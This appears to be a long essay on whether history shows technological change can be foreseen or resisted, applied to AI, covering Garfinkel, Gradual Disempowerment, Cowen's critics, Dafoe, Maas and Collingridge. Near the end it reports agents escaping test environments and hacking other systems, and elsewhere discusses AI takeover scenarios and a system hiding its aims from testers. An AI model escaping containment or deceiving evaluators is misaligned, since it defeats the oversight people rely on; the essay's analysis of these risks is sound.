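France gave all men the vote in 1848. Two years later its parliament took it away from about three million of them, roughly a third. In December 1851 the president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, seized power, restored the vote and had voters approve the coup. Tocqueville was among the deputies arrested during the coup. Frenchmen went on voting for almost twenty years with little say over who governed.

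In the American South, white politicians used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to undo the voting rights that black men had gained after the Civil War. Louisiana had about 130,000 black voters on its rolls in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* also discusses such reversals, citing military coups in Latin America whose leaders wanted less redistribution.

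V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates every country's political system, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. It was the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. By its count, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic, and 72 per cent of the world's population lived under autocracy. The 72 per cent figure depends heavily on India, which V-Dem calls an autocracy with elections but many others still call a democracy.

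Tocqueville was wrong if he meant that democratic government could not be stopped. He was closer to the truth about the decline of hereditary rank, which few countries have reversed. His other claim, that people could guide the change, has proved more accurate.

### Garfinkel on the end of needed workers

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that modern democracy may turn out to be a passing fad. His first argument is based only on how long democracy has lasted. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Social trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse, as Greek democracy and European witch-hunting did. Someone who knew nothing else about democracy would have little reason to expect it to last.

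The second part explains the recent exception, drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson. Before industry, elites lived off land, which a poor majority could easily seize and divide. Industrial elites have less to fear from what voters will demand, because factories are harder to split up, their owners can threaten to build elsewhere, and employers gain from schools that teach their future workers. Refusing to share power is also riskier for them, because workers crowd into cities where they can organise, a strike in one industry stops others, and a government that fights with mass armies has to arm the people it excludes.

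Garfinkel then assumes that machines will eventually do everything people can do more cheaply. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would cost an employer nothing. Refusing conscription would achieve nothing if machines did the fighting, and automated policing might put down a revolt. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, the majority would have good reason to vote for drastic redistribution, and nobody could defend the gap as a reward for work. On this view, democracy flourishes in the period between industrialisation and full automation. Garfinkel says that theories of democracy are hard to confirm, but would bet on a major decline.

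One reader replied to the first part that "often" needs a count. Christianity, Islam and the state have all lasted well over a thousand years without a reversal. Nobody has a list of social trends that would show what share of two-century-old ones survive. The second part relies on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, so every doubt about the theory applies to it too. If parties extended the vote to beat other parties, they may still want voters when employers no longer need labor. But the theory also points to a danger that Garfinkel's readers can miss. The vote worked as a promise because it was hard to take back, and automation would make taking it back easier.

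Athens is a good test of the link between military service and votes, since its navy needed poor men to row. According to Ober, poor men gained political rights after the revolution of 508 BC, a generation before Themistocles built the fleet, so the need for rowers was not why Athens gave them the vote. Their service may still have helped them keep it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument from democracy to the economy and culture, and from the distant future to the steady adoption of AI. Their scenario needs no rebellious machine and no sudden leap in ability. It has six steps:

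1. Economies, cultures and states produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people. AI will be better at pursuing those rewards.
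5. The systems affect one another. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes the next replacement easier.
6. If all of them drift the same way, people may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. For states, it comes from three needs. Governments need taxes, which gives them a reason to keep their people productive. They need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse an order. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Governments also need officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply a law.

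Oil states offer a rough preview of how AI could affect democracy. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and of rich families. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil in 1969, but it was already a democracy, and it kept taxing its people and needing their work.

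Being needed has often failed to protect people. Athenians depended on slaves to dig their silver and gave them no say. Southern landowners needed black farm workers in 1900 as much as ever, and took away their votes partly to keep their wages low and keep them obedient. Protection seems to depend on whether people can withhold something that those in power need. The second step as stated therefore has a serious gap, but repairing it doesn't save the optimist's case, because workers who aren't needed have no leverage even if they can strike.

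### Would people notice, and could they stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on these systems to restrain one another, because influence between them works in either direction. Governments regulate companies and voters punish governments, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to sway politicians and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If machines take most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people will depend entirely on the state instead of on employers, at a time when the state no longer depends on its citizens.

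In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who worked on the paper, responded to two further objections. Wiblin first suggested that people would receive the profits from AI because they would own the systems. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power also became figureheads. Duvenaud conceded that he had no decisive account of how people would be left without even a small share of the income for ever. The comparison supports that caution, because English aristocrats lost their dominance but mostly kept their property, an outcome many people would accept.

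Wiblin's other objection was that people without jobs would have more time for politics, and AI to help them. Duvenaud thinks this would make things worse. States can tolerate protest when most people have to be at work, but might not survive if a third of the population could block roads every day. They would therefore restrict protest, and they would no longer need to let people move about freely for the sake of the economy. This prediction depends on machines taking over policing as well as office work, because a government that relied on human police would be in a weak position against millions of idle citizens.

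Pensioners are a better reason for hope. They pay less tax than workers, do no military service and rarely strike, but governments in most rich democracies treat them generously because they vote. This suggests that once people have the vote, it gives them some power even without other leverage. But nobody has seen an electorate made up entirely of people in the pensioners' position. Pensioners live among workers, who expect to retire one day and would object if the government stopped their parents' pensions.

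### Why a good record may not carry over

Every success at shaping an earlier technology came while governments and companies needed people. The House of Commons could let press licensing lapse in 1695 partly because the Crown needed the Commons to grant taxes for a war with France. *NeuroImage*'s editors could set up a rival journal because a publisher needs editors whom authors trust. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would take away this bargaining power.

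Suppose that societies had brought nine of the last ten upheavals under control by building new institutions. That record would be good evidence about the next upheaval only if people still had the same means of pressing for new institutions. If the upheaval removed those means, the record would still be a good one, but we could infer very little from it, and the outcome would be more uncertain than either optimists or pessimists tend to say.

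The older record applies as long as people's work is valuable, and Kulveit and colleagues think people can act now. They suggest taxing income from AI, legally limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and measuring how much influence people still have. They regard most such limits as stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind others that did not. The first author to leave an established journal faces a similar problem, but here the disadvantage falls on a whole country.

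### Democracy without politics

Much research on AI and democracy is instead about whether AI could help randomly chosen groups of citizens discuss a question and reach agreement. One such system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that people with opposing views can all accept. The political scientists Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object that this work assumes citizens who set aside their interests. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell writes that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without the politics.

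In Farrell and Han's account, people come to politics through groups such as parties, churches and unions, and work out what they want by belonging to them. They call groups that form around a shared problem, and last, "publics". The losers of an election accept the result because they expect to compete again. A group of strangers who meet for a few weekends can't give people that expectation, however good their discussion.

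The longest example in *AI and Democratic Publics* is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Muslim centres, churches, childcare providers and rural workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and others welcomed the ruling. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years meeting to bargain over such differences, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social laws through a state senate with a one-vote majority. In another example, doctors, patients and donors' families argued for ten years about the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys, before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept.

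Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast, and they think the Habermas Machine might also be useful inside a coalition. They worry more about campaigns that use AI to send each voter a separate message. Such a campaign may win an election cheaply, but its voters will have no ties to one another and will split up at the first disagreement.

Their criticism also applies to the theories of democracy's decline. Acemoglu and Robinson treat all the poor as a single player who never has trouble organising, and Garfinkel writes about elites and common people in much the same way. In practice, somebody has to organise strikes and keep parties running. A population without groups that do this could lose its influence while its work was still valuable, and one with them could keep some influence after its work stopped being valuable. Farrell and Han don't discuss what would happen to ISAIAH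 if nobody needed childcare workers, so they don't answer Kulveit and colleagues on that point.

### Handing over one task at a time

A government could end up leaving most of its decisions to AI by delegating one task after another, such as drafting a bill, checking benefit claims or advising a minister on how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which people still hold elections and politicians still sign the laws, but AI systems do nearly all the work in between, even though nobody decided to let AI govern. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) proposes keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, because people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disputes. It also proposes using the models to help citizens find information and organise.

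## Does history show that such changes cannot be foreseen or resisted?

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to limit what AI systems may own or decide while people still have the power to insist on such limits. Some people conclude from history that these efforts are misguided, because nobody can foresee the effects of such a major technology. Others conclude that they are futile, because rival states and companies will overtake anyone who holds back. The two arguments need different evidence, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

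### Cowen on print and fire

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case from unpredictability soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). It has seven steps:

1. Nobody who was alive when printing began had any real idea what it would change. The same goes for fossil fuels and fire.
2. AI is a change on that scale, so nobody can foresee its effects beyond the short term.
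3. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. Cowen calls this attitude "radical agnosticism".
4. Arguing about it makes people gloomier without making them better informed, because destruction is easier to describe than a changed world that still works.
5. Staying put isn't possible. Americans have lived through an unusually calm period of national dominance and slow technological change, and it is ending anyway.
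6. Going ahead could bring immense benefits. Waiting would risk letting China shape the technology, and no international agreement is within reach.
7. So people should "take the plunge".

Cowen connects print with the wars of religion and with the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but holds that anyone replaying history would still choose to have print. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has helped to fund some of it.

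### Did nobody see it coming?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Cowen almost line by line, doubts the first step of Cowen's argument. Mowshowitz thinks a person in 1440 could have predicted much about print in broad terms, but he names nobody who did. Pope Leo X is a reasonable candidate because his order on approving books shows that he feared errors of faith before Luther attacked the Church. Leo foresaw the kind of trouble that was coming but not its scale, and he did not foresee the scientific revolution.

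People have predicted the effects of some later inventions more accurately. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a short memorandum for the British government on a uranium bomb, which nobody had yet built. They predicted that its radiation would kill people downwind, that no shelter would protect a city, and that the best defence would be a threat to retaliate with a similar bomb. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. His figure is somewhat above modern estimates, and he expected the warming to be pleasant and much slower than it has been.

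These forecasters understood the mechanisms involved, and they predicted physical effects more reliably than what societies would do. "No one" is therefore too strong. If AI is similar, it makes sense to check whether the technical arguments about it hold up, which Cowen's fourth step discourages.

### From "nobody knows" to "probably fine"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts the uncertainty but rejects the third step. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he describes the fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea how this will go, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that wouldn't make the danger 1 per cent. The items aren't equally likely, and anyone could shrink the figure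 further by dividing the harmless ones more finely.

Past cases can't provide a figure either until someone decides which ones count. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. Alexander replies that a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, and each time the earlier one has disappeared. Anthropologists would object to that count, since some of these species coexisted for a long time and interbred. But the reply does show that Cowen needs to justify comparing AI with print and fire, which the essay doesn't do.

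Alexander's own rule is no better. He says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone totally uncertain about AI would then give a 50 per cent chance to each of three statements: AI will kill everyone, AI will make everyone rich, and AI will change very little. Those probabilities can't all be right, because at most one of the statements can be true. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, but he said he reached that figure by thinking about the question for a long time, not by applying the rule.

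Mowshowitz thinks many different scenarios could end in disaster. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the moves but can predict the result. Similarly, Mowshowitz argues, something smarter and faster than people, and easy to copy, would probably end up in control whichever path events took, and few of those paths would be good for us. If that's right, disaster can be likely even though each path to it is unlikely. The argument assumes that AI would act as an opponent rather than a tool, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

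### Does ignorance favour haste?

Suppose a technology would cause a loss of 1,000 if it went badly wrong, and delaying it would cause a loss of 20. If the delay would reveal for certain whether the technology was safe, and people would drop it if it wasn't, waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. If the delay would reveal a real danger only three times in ten, the threshold rises to about 7 per cent. In general, waiting is better when the chance of disaster is greater than *c*/(*rL*), where *c* is the loss from delay, *r* the chance that the delay reveals a real danger in time, and *L* the loss from disaster.

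So when people don't know what will happen, they have reason to be cautious if they can learn something by waiting, and to move quickly if they can't. Cowen grants that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly, which is a reason to advance in short steps and reassess after each one rather than plunge ahead.

Cowen answers that the danger will come anyway, because others will go ahead. In the formula, this makes *r* very small, since learning about a danger does little for a country that can't prevent it. Mowshowitz compares AI to an aeroplane that may not land safely, and argues that even if everyone will have to board some plane eventually, they should work on its safety first. His argument works only if the passengers can delay the flight, so the case for haste depends far more on rivalry than on Cowen's claims about prediction.

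### Is print a fair sample?

Cowen's examples are among the most successful technologies in history, and the people judging them inherited the benefits. A German villager who died in the Thirty Years' War got nothing from the scientific revolution. Someone who started from leaded petrol or asbestos would be less eager to press ahead with a new technology. But Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen that nearly all past inventions did more good than harm, and he thinks this is true even of most inventions that people suppressed, so a wider sample might not change the overall balance much.

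A larger difficulty is that nobody would survive to record a technology that killed everyone. Any society that looks back will find that it has survived so far, whether its inventions were safe or it was lucky. The historical record still provides some evidence, because people can survive near misses and describe them, and historians of print haven't found anything close to an extinction. That is a reason not to worry about printing, but it applies to AI only if the two are dangerous in similar ways.

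### Has Cowen changed his mind?

In public, Cowen has kept the conclusion but now argues for it mainly from rivalry between countries. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published in The Free Press in March 2026, warns that a government may be tempted to slow AI but that America's enemies won't. Cowen has also become more willing to make forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports a speech in New York in which Cowen said that AI would change most jobs but would not bring mass unemployment, and that the hard part would be adjusting psychologically, socially and institutionally. That is a fairly specific claim about the effects of a radical technology. It may count as a short-term prediction, which the 2023 essay allowed, but people who predict mass unemployment could defend their forecast in the same way.

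Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people mostly gave him optimistic advice, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Their advice is consistent with their fears, because people who expect AI to become dangerous usually expect it to become powerful first, and no one could profit from a bet on human extinction.

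### Dafoe on rivalry

Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, still has defenders in the AI industry. The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate all work, claims that we do not control our technological path and that full automation is inevitable, according to the Cosmos Institute. The institute rejects these claims, saying they excuse people who build harmful things.

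In the middle of the twentieth century, writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a living force that drags people along. Later historians looked more closely and found only people making decisions. Early bicycles, for example, came in several competing forms, and nobody knew which would win. By the time the political scientist Allan Dafoe was a graduate student at Cornell, his teachers thought no serious person believed in technological determinism. Dafoe tried to give the theory a more respectable basis in 2015. He restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, by which time he led a team on safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

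Dafoe thinks both groups described what they could see. Historians who study a single invention find choices everywhere, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as the steady growth in the energy societies use. He compares the two groups to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes ripples and others that stones make splashes, and they laugh at a colleague who says the Moon moves the sea. The colleague is right, but can't explain how the Moon causes the tides.

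Dafoe attributes those trends to competition. If one group gains an advantage by using a new technology, it can eventually take trade, land or people from groups that don't. Those groups can still decline the technology, as opponents of determinism say, but they will then lose the resources they need to live as they choose. Historians of daily life seldom see this happen, because wars are rare in any one year and because leaders who anticipate defeat copy their rivals in advance.

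This last point makes the theory hard to test. Leaders who have to adopt a weapon will behave the same way as leaders who wrongly believe they have to. A society that declines a technology and prospers doesn't refute the theory either, since its rivals may not have arrived yet. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study by two political scientists, offers a partial test, with more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries took up twenty technologies over the last two centuries. It finds that countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more rivals, as Dafoe would predict, but this doesn't show that they had no choice.

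British electricity shows that economic pressure can still leave much to be decided. Before the First World War, London had more than sixty electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, partly because local councils wanted to control their own supply. Dafoe, following the historian Thomas Hughes, cites this as a political preference that gave way when it became too expensive. (He says the preference lasted until the Second World War, but Parliament voted for a national grid in 1926.) Cost pushed Britain towards joining up its power stations, but Parliament could still choose who would own the grid. It chose a public board, at a time when private holding companies controlled most of the American industry.

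### Japan until 1853

Dafoe's main case is Japan, where Portuguese traders introduced guns in 1543. Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and warlords used them to fight for control of the country. The Tokugawa family won in 1600. Its government, the shogunate, licensed gunsmiths and became their main customer. In the 1630s it banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. After that, the Dutch were the only Europeans it allowed to trade, and they did so from a small island at Nagasaki.

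Japan's shogunate restricted guns but never eliminated them. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept large numbers of guns, under licence, to protect their crops from boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their castles. Japan did mostly stop improving its guns, and many of its soldiers still had matchlocks of a sixteenth-century type in 1853. Dafoe's account, in which the shogunate paid gunsmiths not to make guns until people had forgotten how, therefore goes too far.

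The restriction suited the samurai, the hereditary warriors at the top of society, whose skill with a sword counted for less against a farmer with a gun. It lasted because the country was at peace and the sea separated it from rivals. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says that a people on the open plains of Asia would have had much less freedom to fall behind.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Two were steamers that could move against the wind. He said he would come back for an answer with more ships, and he returned early in 1854. The shogunate signed a treaty that March. Its officials had foreseen the danger, because the Dutch had warned them the year before Perry arrived, but they could do very little about it.

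The order that the shogunate had tried to protect collapsed over the next fifteen years. Western ships bombarded two of the domains most hostile to foreigners, which then bought Western weapons and helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868. The new government introduced conscription in 1873 and soon abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. By 1905 Japan had won a war against Russia.

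Dafoe chose Japan partly because it fits the theory very well, and he says that few cases are so clean. China faced the same Western powers, lost a war to Britain in 1842, and responded much more weakly. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, explain the difference partly by what the two countries' elites believed. Koyama and two co-authors (2018) argue that size mattered, because an outside threat pushes a small country to centralise but makes conflicting demands on a large one. On either explanation, pressure from rivals did not by itself determine the response. The Qing dynasty also lasted until 1912, seventy years after its defeat, so falling behind did not bring it down quickly.

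How long a society can safely decline a technology depends on how quickly the technology strengthens its rivals. Suppose two countries start equally strong, one gains a fixed advantage in growth from a technology the other declines, and the second is safe until its rival is ten times as strong. If the advantage is 1 per cent a year, the second country has about 231 years. At 10 per cent it has 24 years, and if the rival's strength doubles every year it has little more than three. The numbers are invented and leave out almost everything about real wars, but they show that Japan's two centuries of isolation are no guide to a technology that improves much faster than the musket. By the same reasoning, a country risks little militarily by declining a use of AI that gives its rivals no advantage, such as chatbots in primary schools.

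### Where Dafoe thinks people still have influence

Dafoe thinks effort is still worthwhile if people put it where it will last, rather than where the system will counteract it. He notes that military competition has weakened and that countries share more of a common culture than they did a century ago, so societies now have somewhat more room to choose their course. He also thinks that individuals matter a great deal at critical moments, and gives this as a reason for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its founders. Working for a competitor in the race gives him some interest in believing that the race can't be stopped and that insiders can guide it, though that doesn't make him wrong.

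Much of the interview is about the order in which technologies arrive. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car, which would have made drivers safer from the start. Researchers can likewise develop a vaccine before an epidemic, or safety methods before the AI systems that need them. Dafoe favours this approach but sees two obstacles. The first is identifying two paths that would both work, which is valuable knowledge that businesses are already looking for. The second is predicting which path would have better consequences many steps later.

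Companies may also do the work anyway. Researchers worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It also made chatbots much more useful. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers, the market might have produced something similar about two years later. So he would concentrate on dangers that companies have little reason to solve for today's products, such as a future system that hides its real aims from the people testing it.

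He is more doubtful about switching to a wholly different path, and thinks people overrate the chance that early investment could have made wind and solar power win much sooner. The Cosmos Institute draws the opposite lesson from renewable energy, which it treats as a model for AI that keeps people in charge. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, after Germany guaranteed high payments for solar electricity and China subsidised the factories. Those governments had to support solar power only until it could compete on its own.

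Agreement between rivals would relieve the pressure directly. Dafoe argues that if countries could coordinate, they could use AI only as far as it was safe, even if nobody had fully solved alignment. He adds that hostile powers could still end up at war even if their AI systems were well aligned. In his sixth step, Cowen assumes that no such agreement is possible, citing the weakness of the United Nations and the war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz replies that this attitude makes the race faster and less safe. Rivals have sometimes held back. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and most states then signed a treaty against them, although the Soviet Union, which also signed, secretly built a huge programme.

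### Maas and the paths that left few traces

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance who blogs as criticalmaas, thinks people reach determinist conclusions partly because they throw away the evidence against them. Faced with an ancient society that took an unusual technological path, they say that it wasn't a proper technological civilisation. Maas considers five tests they might use and rejects them all:

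| Test of a "true" technological civilisation | Maas's objection |
|---|---|
| It has the familiar signs, such as monuments, roads and armies | If the signs include the technologies in question, it is circular to say that all civilisations developed them |
| It left great and lasting art | Much great work perished or was never written down |
| It served its people's welfare | Oppressive societies had important technologies too |
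| It outlasted its rivals | States with more advanced technology have fallen to peoples with less |
| It led towards the Industrial Revolution | Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution |

The first test would miss Silbury Hill in southern England, for example. Farmers with no state or writing built it more than four thousand years ago, and it is comparable in volume to the pyramids at Giza. The archaeologist Richard Atkinson estimated that building it took at least as large a share of their resources as the space programme took of America's.

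The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a better reason for setting old cases aside. He argued that under capitalism, the pursuit of profit pushes technical change in a consistent direction, which it didn't do in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that agrarian societies were far from static, and that slow change can even help historians, who can watch one invention take effect before the next arrives. This reply helps more with questions about what an invention did than with whether a modern company could have declined it, because Heilbroner argues that companies face a pressure that ancient villages didn't.

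The evidence that survives can also mislead us about the past. In the second century AD, the Kushan rulers built a wooden tower near modern Peshawar that may have been over four hundred feet high. Lightning struck it repeatedly, and it eventually burned to nothing. Anyone who judged ancient builders by what still stands would think they built only in stone. The Spanish friar Gaspar de Carvajal, who travelled down the Amazon in the early 1540s, described wooden towns that stretched for miles. Later Europeans found forest and dismissed his account, until archaeologists uncovered traces of roads and large settlements.

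These losses make competition look more decisive than it was. Disease killed most of the Amazon's people, up to 95 per cent by one estimate, so their disappearance is not evidence that building in wood was a mistake. But a historian who sees only that stone-building empires remain could easily conclude that the societies that disappeared made worse choices.

The same gap could also hide evidence for Dafoe, because a people who refused a useful weapon and lost everything within a generation would have left few traces. Nobody knows how often the missing societies that declined a technology lived well or were destroyed as a result. Maas's rule of counting premodern cases is therefore better evidence of what has been possible than of how often it has worked. Maas has also compiled about 160 candidate cases, from any period, of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. Many still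 need study, but cases in which people knew what they were giving up are much closer to the choice about AI than societies that simply developed differently.

### When is it easiest to intervene?

Technologies are easiest to shape when least is known about them. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma involves the unpredictability that Cowen stresses, but it also means that a technology becomes harder to shape while people wait for evidence.

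The response to a harm can be slow even when someone has foreseen it. General Motors began selling petrol with added lead in 1923, and the next year five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would gradually poison the public. He was right, and switching fuels would still have been cheap, but the companies selling leaded petrol had more influence than he did. The American government didn't start to phase it out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

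Hughes's idea of technological momentum explains why a system gets harder to change as it grows. It acquires factories, trained staff, suppliers and officials who need it to continue. In the First World War, the German chemical company BASF built up great skill in high-pressure chemistry to make nitrates for explosives. After the war it still had the engineers and plant, so it looked for another use for them and turned to making petrol from coal. This cost far more than imported oil. By 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, badly needed a guaranteed buyer, and it found one in Hitler's government, which wanted fuel for a war.

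Momentum differs from determinism because it builds over time and can be lost. Nobody had to make petrol from coal in 1919, and a shock can redirect even a large system, as the 1973 oil embargo eventually redirected American car makers. Dafoe accepts the idea enough to advise people to ask, before they invest in new infrastructure, whether it will make other choices harder later. He adds that people exaggerate how often an early choice puts history on a worse path, since some technologies are better than their competitors.

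Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve his dilemma. This response to ignorance is very different from Cowen's. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, could keep enough radiologists in practice to manage without it. Keeping them would cost money every year and look wasteful until the AI failed, so a hospital competing on price would be tempted to let them go.

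## Is AI the same kind of thing as these earlier changes?

AI differs from print and leaded petrol in that it can do some work by itself. By late 2026, AI systems were handling some kinds of paid work roughly from order to delivery, including deciding how to do it, which no printing press did. People who compare AI with these earlier technologies usually assume that it does nothing unless somebody uses it. AI is also changing much faster than print did, and only a few companies can build the best systems.

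### Are large models agents?

In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that adding more data and computing power to current designs would not change this. In their account, an agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. They accepted that a machine might do all this one day, but thought existing machines were very far from it.

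The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI's ability to act. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Evaluators then decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

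Farrell and colleagues could reply that scaling alone didn't produce capable agents. Developers also rewarded models during training for finishing tasks, and gave them tools and ways to check their own work. That supports the claim about scaling, but not the expectation that capable agents were a long way off.

The index provides less evidence about the rest of their definition. Clients set the goals, and agents don't keep learning as animals do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi note that developers update the largest models only at long intervals because training is expensive. Between updates, an agent can keep notes, but the underlying model stays the same. The evidence on goals is more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. An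 agent that breaks out to finish a task has taken a step its users didn't choose, even if they set the final goal.

### What the four authors have said since

Shalizi (2025) described the models as less like minds than a new form of information retrieval. Alison Gopnik defended a similar view that October in an episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). Tyler Cowen objected that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were already proving theorems. Gopnik replied that people have put many worked solutions on the web, and that the models reproduce the pattern of the steps. She asked Cowen whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something new about the world.

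Models have since found things that nobody knew, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model worked out the core of a new method for a famous logic problem with no human input. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for about 25 years to argue that many other problems were hard. A proof isn't an experiment, so this doesn't strictly meet Gopnik's test, but no library could have done it. Her comparison still describes where a model gets its knowledge, though it is a rather poor account of what a model can now do with it.

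In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The fourth author, the sociologist James Evans, has moved further toward treating AI systems as agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. The three, who belong to a research team at Google, expect most minds in the future society they describe to be non-biological. But they keep AI in the same historical series as language, writing, law and bureaucracy, each of which let a group know more than any of its members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

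Some of their evidence comes from inside the models. Evans and co-authors found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like an argument among several speakers as they work, and that encouraging this made their answers more accurate. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made these arguments more common. But a model trained on millions of human arguments might well imitate one, so the finding fits Gopnik's account about as well as it fits talk of minds.

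Much of the original thesis still holds if models do act as agents. They still draw on what other people have written, their summaries still leave things out, and they still need institutions around them. The comparison with print is weakened most, because it assumes a person decides on each use. Libel law can punish a printer who chose to print a pamphlet. But if an agent takes two hundred steps to finish a job and one of them causes harm, the person who assigned the job may not have foreseen that step.

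Bureaucracy is a better guide. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that calculate constantly and have drives or tendencies, but nothing we would call an agenda. A tax office can pursue the wrong person for years without any official wishing that person harm. Societies responded with appeals, audits and courts that can overrule officials. Evans and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI, such as a labour department's system that audits a company's hiring software. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge or juror does, whoever holds the post. But human officials can refuse an order or go to prison for obeying it, and it isn't clear what would replace these checks when the official is a program.

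### How long did print wait for its institutions?

England got its first press in 1476, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Counting from those dates, AI has waited far less time for its first rules:

| Step | Date | Time since the technology arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Royal licences for books in English | 1538 | 62 years |
| Leading court ruling on libel | 1605 | 129 years |
| Copyright statute | 1710 | 234 years |
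| Written referee reports at the Royal Society | 1832 | 356 years |
| EU's AI Act comes into force | August 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| Britain calls for an international agreement | November 2026 | 4 years |
| First EU duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 (planned) | 5 years |

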